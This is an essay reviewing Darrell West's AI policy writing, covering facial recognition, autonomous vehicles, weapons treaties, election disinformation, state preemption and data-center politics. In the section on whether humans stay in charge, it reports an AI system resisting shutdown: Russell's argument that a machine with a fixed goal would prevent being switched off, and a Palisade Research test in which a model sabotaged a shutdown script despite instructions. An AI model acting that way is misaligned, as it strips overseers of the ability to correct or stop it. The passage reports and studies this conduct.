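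The charge of neglect goes too far, since the reviewer's own summary includes enforcement against anticompetitive practices and a rethinking of online platforms' legal immunity. West also told Fitch that private firms had made the most important decisions about technology for decades and that many Americans no longer accepted this. He wanted "significant and appropriate regulatory reform" as the leading online retailers gained market share, but he did not specify the reform. He then said that China found two or three big companies easier to track than 300 and could gain an advantage in AI by pooling their data. He seems to have wanted both smaller companies at home and large ones to compete with China.

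The doubt about advisory boards is stronger because West praised companies for setting them up but did not say they should be able to veto a launch. Without that power, a board that found a serious flaw the week before a launch could not stop the product. The outside audits he proposed would help if a regulator required them and could act on the results.

### Facial recognition as a test case

*10 actions that will protect people from facial recognition software* (Brookings, October 2019) sets out ten proposals by West. Under them, a store that compares every customer's face with photographs of suspected shoplifters would have to post a sign at the door telling customers about the camera, delete images after a set time, and discard pictures of bystanders that it did not need. It could not pass images to another company without a clear reason, and it would need a customer's consent before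 using her face for advertising. A horizontal privacy law could impose all of these rules.

The other five proposals concern whether the software works: accuracy standards, technical standards, outside assessments, official certification, and tests on representative faces in real conditions. West wanted very high accuracy in law enforcement, though he gave no figure, because a false match by the police can lead to an arrest, while one in a store might bring over a security guard. As a warning, he cited a Cardiff University study that found thousands of false matches. He mistakenly placed these matches in Australia, but the researchers had studied the police in South Wales.

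West's weakest proposal is to post signs where facial recognition is in use. He wrote that people who object could avoid the area, but a traveler cannot easily avoid an airport. Inspectors would also have to enforce the rule, because people struggle to tell when and why someone is using the technology, which a National Academies briefing calls "stealthy" for that reason.

A more basic limit of accuracy standards is that software that works equally well on every face can still be used for abusive ends, as a witness argued in written testimony published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats. A government that wants to follow protesters, for example, would prefer accurate software. West's 2019 list did not resolve this problem, because it set conditions on using facial recognition but did not ban any use. Microsoft, which sold facial recognition software at the time, supported the Brookings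 initiative that published the list.

By April 2025 West wanted to ban some government uses of AI. In Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025), he wrote that the Department of Homeland Security was using digital tools to search the social media posts of visa and green card applicants for "extremist" rhetoric. He concluded that a national privacy law would help but would not be enough, and that government agencies should not be allowed to use AI or facial recognition to spy on individuals or monitor their public statements. He did not define spying, so Congress would have to decide whether police with a warrant could still use these tools to search for a suspect. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, also looked to courts and lawmakers to keep such surveillance from pushing the country toward authoritarian rule.

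### Driverless cars and the fifty states

West first argued for uniform rules when writing about driverless cars. His 2016 report called the fragmentation of 50 state governments the biggest obstacle to these vehicles in the United States. He quoted Chris Urmson, formerly of Google, who said that 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years. Five states had passed laws, and no two of them shared definitions or a licensing system. West argued that a company cannot design a car for Texas that is illegal in Illinois, and he repeated the point to Fitch four years later.

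West's argument for uniform rules is a good one about how companies build cars, since families and truckers cross state lines. It is weaker for robotaxis, which can stay in one city. In Brookings' *How autonomous vehicles could change cities* (2025), West reported driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin, which are in three different states. Companies had started these services without the uniform rules he had thought so important, and he did not mention such rules in the article.

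San Francisco's robotaxis also show the risk of uniform rules. In 2016 West called California's law overly restrictive because it required a driver in the front seat, and he expected federal regulators to require a licensed driver too. California later dropped its requirement. If a federal rule had imposed the same mistake on every state, no state could have tried anything else.

Technological delays also held back driverless cars. In *Moving forward*, the summary of the 2016 report, West expected them to enter the market by 2021. By the launch of *Turning Point* in August 2020, he acknowledged that progress had slowed and correctly predicted that they would appear in ride-sharing before ordinary people could buy them. Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge* (2026) gives a forecast of about 350,000 robotaxis by 2035.

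### Weapons and treaties

One country's rules cannot determine how other countries fight. In 2017 Allen and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company on whose board Allen sat, coined "hyperwar" for combat that AI makes faster than humans can decide. Allen argues that the side that observes, decides and acts faster usually wins. Software can sort intelligence and suggest a response in moments, so a commander who insists on approving each step may lose to one who does not.

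Allen nevertheless wanted a human to make the decision to kill. The law of war requires a commander to judge whether force is necessary, to tell fighters from civilians, and to use no more force than the mission needs. At the book launch, he said no algorithm was anywhere near able to do this. He also expected some opponents not to care.

West asked Reddit users to imagine a hundred drones attacking an aircraft carrier, a case in which human control would be hard to maintain. No officer could approve a hundred separate shots in time, so a human would probably approve the defense as a whole and let the software choose the targets. Whether that counts as human control depends on the definition. West's 2022 paper for federal agencies also reported an argument by Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor, that people may not be very good at overseeing algorithms and can add their own biases.

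In *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence* (March 2021), Allen and West called for agreements that would include China and Russia, as a way to escape the race for speed. Countries would apply ethical principles to military AI, leave attack decisions to humans and keep AI out of nuclear command. They would also agree not to attack power grids or hospitals without provocation, share information about weapons testing, and accept inspections. Allen and West cited the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as proof that enemies can reach agreements.

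The comparison has limits because an inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval today may not need it after a software update. In his 2022 paper, West also listed the first use of nuclear weapons among the things that countries had agreed to outlaw. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans their use, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

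### Will humans stay in charge?

West told Fitch that people would stay "very much in control" of AI "if we take the right policy actions," but warned that bad decisions could let developments spiral out of control quickly. On Reddit he called Elon Musk's warnings about AI overblown. He worried more about immediate threats such as bias, secrecy and danger to human safety, and he thought conscious AI was generations away. He relied largely on history, arguing that new technologies cause problems and people solve them with laws and regulations.

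A Reddit user asked West how to keep a sophisticated system's goals aligned with those of its creators. He recommended hiring ethicists and building ethics into the design. Ethicists can help a company choose good goals, but engineers also need a way to make a trained system adopt them, and alignment researchers have not found a reliable one.

Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Human Compatible* (2019) why this could matter so much. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The machine does not have to be conscious, so West's view of consciousness does not answer the argument. His appeal to history does not answer it either if people cannot reverse the first serious failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and called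 for an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

West had good reason to put near-term harms first in 2020, when biased software was already hurting people and a machine that resisted its makers was mostly hypothetical. Some evidence of the behavior Russell described has appeared since then. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found in an artificial test that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The auditors West proposes could catch such behavior if they tested for it, but not if they only compared results between groups of people. Many researchers who fear a loss of control also want outside audits, reviews before release and treaties, but with different tests and the power to stop a release.

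West and Allen wanted AI kept out of nuclear command because it "could create an existential threat to humanity" and because nobody fully understands how it learns.

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear programs. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a patchwork of institutions instead. West's list of his Brookings publications, which runs to January 2026, has no title on superintelligence or loss of control. The dangers he named in his 2025 surveillance article were the spread of false narratives and threats to privacy, safety and security.

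## Elections, public distrust and the contest over who regulates AI

West studied false information online before he proposed rules for AI. In his 2017 Brookings report, *How to combat fake news and disinformation*, he used "fake news" to mean false stories from sites that pose as news outlets and "disinformation" to mean organized campaigns that can disrupt elections or governments. He recommended different remedies to five groups.

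| Group | What West asked of them |
|---|---|
| Governments | Support independent journalism; do not censor content or make platforms liable for falsehoods |
| News organizations | Correct false stories without making them look legitimate |
| Technology companies | Detect and flag hoaxes, cut off their advertising income, enforce real names |
| Schools and their funders | Teach people to judge news sources |
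| Readers | Follow varied sources and be skeptical |

Facebook funded the report and stood to gain from its advice against liability, but West still had respectable reasons for giving it. Germany had just passed a law allowing fines of up to $57 million for large platforms that left up illegal posts, and critics expected companies to delete lawful posts too, to avoid being fined. In the Philippines, a senator wanted prison terms of up to five years for publishing "fake news," under a definition broad enough to cover investigative reporters.

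The evidence for warning labels was mixed. Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth found that marking a Facebook post "disputed" cut the share of readers who believed it by 10 percentage points. David Rand and Gordon Pennycook of Yale surveyed 7,500 people and found that such tags made them only 3.7 percentage points more likely to recognize a false headline. West reported both results and concluded that labels were not enough.

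West argued for real names on the grounds that people behave worse when they are anonymous. But a real-name register would identify a government's critics as well as trolls, and the source he cited on registration is an article about internet regulation in China. By 2025 he was objecting to federal agencies searching immigrants' social media posts, and a real-name rule would make those searches easier.

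### AI in the 2024 election

In the spring of 2023, the Republican National Committee answered Joe Biden's reelection announcement with an AI-generated video of a dystopian future. West saw the video as a sign of what was coming, and in *How AI will transform the 2024 elections*, published by Brookings that May, he predicted that campaigns would respond to events within minutes. He also expected them to use commercial data to find undecided voters, who made up 6 percent of the electorate in one April poll, and tailor messages to them. He warned that anyone would be able to make a convincing fake without technical skill, and that no rule required them to disclose it. He repeated the point about undecided voters in Katie Couric Media's *How A.I. Could Sway the 2024 Election* in January 2024.

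Two months before the vote, West and his Brookings colleague Elaine Kamarck published *Lies that Kill* (Kamarck and West 2024). It traced disinformation to cheap technology, organized networks and the money those networks make from subscriptions, advertising and merchandise. At the launch, transcribed in Brookings' *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024), West said the profits had surprised him most. He cited research by the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt showing that the Ku Klux Klan raised $25 million in 1924, more than $300 million in today's money. Much of that came from membership fees and official robes, so it is better evidence that hatred is profitable than that lying is. Kamarck presented most of the remedies, including real-name registration, fines for deepfakes, independent audits and holding companies responsible for damage. The last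 of these goes further than West had gone in 2017.

West also said at the launch that 20,000 votes in a handful of states might decide the election, and that he would worry less about disinformation if there were no Electoral College. Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by about 230,000 votes combined. Kamala Harris would have carried all three states and become president if about 115,000 Trump voters in the right places, under 1 percent of the votes cast there, had switched to her. West was right that a small shift could decide the result, but these margins don't show whether falsehoods caused one.

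Two days after the election, West argued in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024) that false claims had at least affected how people saw the candidates and the issues. He acknowledged that ordinary causes such as inflation and border security also played a part. His evidence was that voters were gloomier about the economy, crime and immigration than official statistics suggested they should be. That gap has other possible explanations. For example, prices stay high after inflation falls, and people can resent them without believing a false story.

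West also wrote that apprehensions and releases at the border had dropped under Biden and were comparable to the numbers under Trump. But the Border Patrol recorded more than two million encounters at the southern border in both fiscal 2022 and 2023, over twice its highest annual count in Trump's first term, and the numbers fell sharply only in 2024. West also claimed that native-born Americans commit crimes at three times the rate of immigrants. The figures he gave were 1,100 per 100,000 for the native-born, 800 for legal immigrants and 400 for undocumented immigrants, so the native-born rate was close to three times the undocumented rate but only about 1.4 times the rate for legal immigrants.

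Research on AI content in 2024 partly supports his forecast. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Fakes became easy to make, as West expected, but they made up a small share of the falsehoods people saw. Neither result covers private, targeted messages, so his prediction about undecided voters remains largely untested.

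Most experts expected AI to make existing election threats more common rather than create new ones, the Atlantic Council (2024) reported in October, and this was closer to what happened. Foreign disinformation was also unremarkable around Election Day, according to Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated* (2024), although one expert cautioned that preparation may have been the reason.

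West's 2023 forecast treated AI as a tool for campaigns, but by the 2026 midterms candidates were also campaigning against it. Candidates and their allies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads that featured data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, ABC News reported in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

### From distrust to regulation

West had predicted something like this in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, May 2025). He argued that new technologies go through a common cycle in which companies promote a product, people adopt it, its harms accumulate and become public, people lose trust and demand action, and politicians pass rules. He gave cars, television and the internet as examples. He also drew on *Techlash* (2023) by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who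 expected rapid innovation and concentrated wealth to provoke demands for regulation, as they had in the early 20th century.

As evidence of lost trust, West cited a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of US adults had concerns about AI. But people with such concerns may still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. The 2018 polls, in which more people wanted AI regulated than did not, had the same limitation. West's claim that the worry crosses party lines is more useful, because shared concern would give politicians in both parties a reason to respond.

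West also cited events in Washington as evidence. Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, which West credited with putting guardrails on the federal government's own use of the technology. The order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had gained access to sensitive federal data and was deploying AI across agencies. West thought the unpopularity of Musk's team had already helped Democrats in state and local elections. But the team was also cutting budgets, so voters' anger at it was not necessarily about AI.

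These events gave people grounds for a backlash, but the industry won despite public doubts, which fits poorly with the last step of the argument. West expected the politics to shift but did not say when, so a year without new rules cannot prove him wrong. A fairer test would be to look for cases where the cycle stops early or runs in a different order.

Public distrust makes regulation more likely, but it may be neither enough nor necessary. In 2023 West blamed "policy inaction" in the early days of social media for a "current dystopia of extremism, polarization, and disinformation." Harm and distrust had been plain for years, yet Congress had not even passed the national privacy law he wanted. By contrast, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

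### Who gets to write the rules

People who want AI regulated can turn to their state legislature when Congress does nothing. West welcomed state action in *California charts the future of AI* (2023), a Brookings article on an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom. The order directed state agencies to study the risks of AI and revise how they buy it. West reasoned that companies cannot make 50 versions of a product, so California, with a budget of over $310 billion, could set standards that sellers would follow everywhere.

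He had used the same fact about companies to argue for uniform national rules on driverless cars. The two positions are compatible if he wants one good standard and does not mind who sets it. California's purchasing rule, however, binds only companies that want to sell to the state, and they can build a special version for a customer that large.

Two years later, West made his broadest defense of the states in *The war over federalism*, written with the economist William Gale. Gale and West (2025) objected to Washington and some states imposing their preferences on others over abortion, vaccines, elections and policing. They called Trump's expansion of national power "a dangerous usurpation of state and local rights." The article does not mention AI, so it does not show what West thinks of federal AI law. Judging by the title of a 2022 work on his publication list, "Why Federalism Has Become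 Risky for American Democracy," he has not always presented state power as a safeguard.

West was more direct, though brief, about a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In the backlash article, he listed it among the technology industry's gains that public anger could reverse. That implies disapproval, but he did not say whether he would accept preemption as part of a strong national law.

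The proposal was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending package of 2025. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, supporters of the proposal wanted consistent rules and time for Congress to write a national framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for it in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. He pointed to more than 1,000 AI measures pending around the country and warned that conflicting rules would hold back new businesses, investment and consumer choice. He added that states could still pass rules that did not single out AI.

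The number of pending bills overstates the problem, because many never become law. The governors of Virginia and California vetoed broad AI bills, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed 18 narrower laws, and a small company selling in every state would have to track each of them. Thierer's worry also has precedent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress overrode state laws on earlier technologies, one of its main aims was to keep a national industry from fragmenting.

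Opponents replied that Congress normally replaces state rules with federal ones. AI Frontiers published an article arguing that the moratorium would instead remove nearly all of the state rules without replacing them. Some commentators compared it to a 1998 law on internet taxes, but that law covered only taxation and began as a three-year ban. A critic in Lawfare added that states could not act even against measurable harm, such as discriminatory lending. Thierer's exception partly answers this, since a general ban on lending discrimination could still apply to software, but it would not help with risks specific to AI.

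The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. House Republicans considered trying again that November through the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. That attempt also failed. In December Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, he also asked his advisers to draft a bill to override them. Proposals to override state laws continued in 2026, but Congress had not enacted one by early December.

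In his order, Trump told his advisers to leave certain state powers intact in their draft. These included states' own purchasing of AI, the method West had admired in California, and most regulation of data centers, the issue on which the backlash became strongest.

### Data centers as a test

In *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (Brookings, January 2026), West and Nicol Turner Lee proposed calming the opposition with legally binding, public contracts between a developer and the place where it wants to build. Each contract would specify jobs, tax revenue, water use, noise and who pays for new power lines. A public website would track whether the company kept its promises, and the company could face lawsuits or fines if it broke them. Exit fees would protect residents and utilities if the data center closed early.

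The communities Turner Lee and West described obtained very different terms. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, limited one developer to 20,000 gallons of water a day. In El Paso, Texas, Meta received an 80 percent cut in property taxes for 35 years, and expected to use 750,000 gallons a day at first and employ 100 permanent workers. Turner Lee and West warned elsewhere in the report that a tax break might outlast the data center it was meant to attract, but they did not apply the warning to El Paso. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are parties to deals described in the report, which discloses that all four donate to Brookings.

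Public agreements of this kind are also hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists began searching in early 2026 and found eight, as it explained in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. In *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (2026), Greg LeRoy, who runs a watchdog group on economic development subsidies, doubted that the largest data centers could deliver much.

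Public opinion was changing faster than such negotiations could proceed. In August 2026 West returned to the subject in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, which compares two national polls. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans supported building data centers and 42 percent opposed it. In 2026, 64 percent did not think it was good to build them "at a rapid rate." The two polls measure different opinions, since someone could support construction but dislike the pace. Pollsters in Wisconsin measured the change better by repeating one question. The share of voters there who thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 69 percent in March and then 76 percent, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*.

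West attributed the shift partly to electricity bills and partly to AI itself. People who fear for their jobs or resent technology billionaires can do little about how a company develops its models, but a data center needs local permits, and residents can turn up to oppose them. He called data centers a "convenient proxy" for these larger worries. This is plausible, but it complicates his account of regulation, in which politicians respond to documented harm. Here they may be responding to a harm that voters expect before anyone has measured it. Seventy-seven percent of people in the 2026 poll worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. In January, Turner Lee and West had written that the data centers' share of rising costs was very hard to pinpoint, and cited research that attributed much of the increase to power lines, storms and the price of natural gas.

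West wrote that if several prominent supporters of data centers lost, other politicians might embrace more moratoriums, pauses and audits, as New York and many local communities already had. Some candidates had changed position before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development." By August he wanted to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives, Axios reported in *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate backed a one-year moratorium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

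Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had called on him to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Texas Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*).

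That analysis cannot show that Republicans who backed data centers lost their seats because of that support. Republicans were losing across the country, and these candidates might have lost anyway. The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding on data centers directly. Arria (2026) reported in *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* that voters approved 40 of 41 proposals to restrict data centers. However, the 41 measures were in only ten states, and people who put a proposal on the ballot usually choose places where they expect to win.

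West's prediction of a backlash therefore held up, and within about a week of the election Newsweek reported that more cities were moving to ban data centers. His prediction about AI regulation is harder to judge, because blocking a data center does not require anyone to test a hiring program for bias or protect a patient's records. People who mainly object to noise and electricity bills may lose interest once a company pays for its own power, but if data centers are a proxy for AI, the same voters should also support rules for the software. A pollster could separate the two motives by asking some people about a data center and others about a factory that would use as much land, water and power.

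In *How the 2026 midterms could reshape data center policy*, Turner Lee and West (2026) considered which policies could gain momentum after the elections. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, so governors, state legislatures and local councils can act more easily.

In August West had warned that their success could slow construction, upset technology companies' plans and hurt the wider economy. These companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that AI use will grow quickly, and much of the recent rise in the stock market depends on a few of them. West did not estimate how large a slowdown would cause this harm, and the effect would depend on where the restrictions applied. A company refused permission in one county can build in another, while a statewide moratorium in Texas would be much harder to avoid. Scarcity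 could also raise the value of existing data centers, so some of the companies West was worried about might gain from it.
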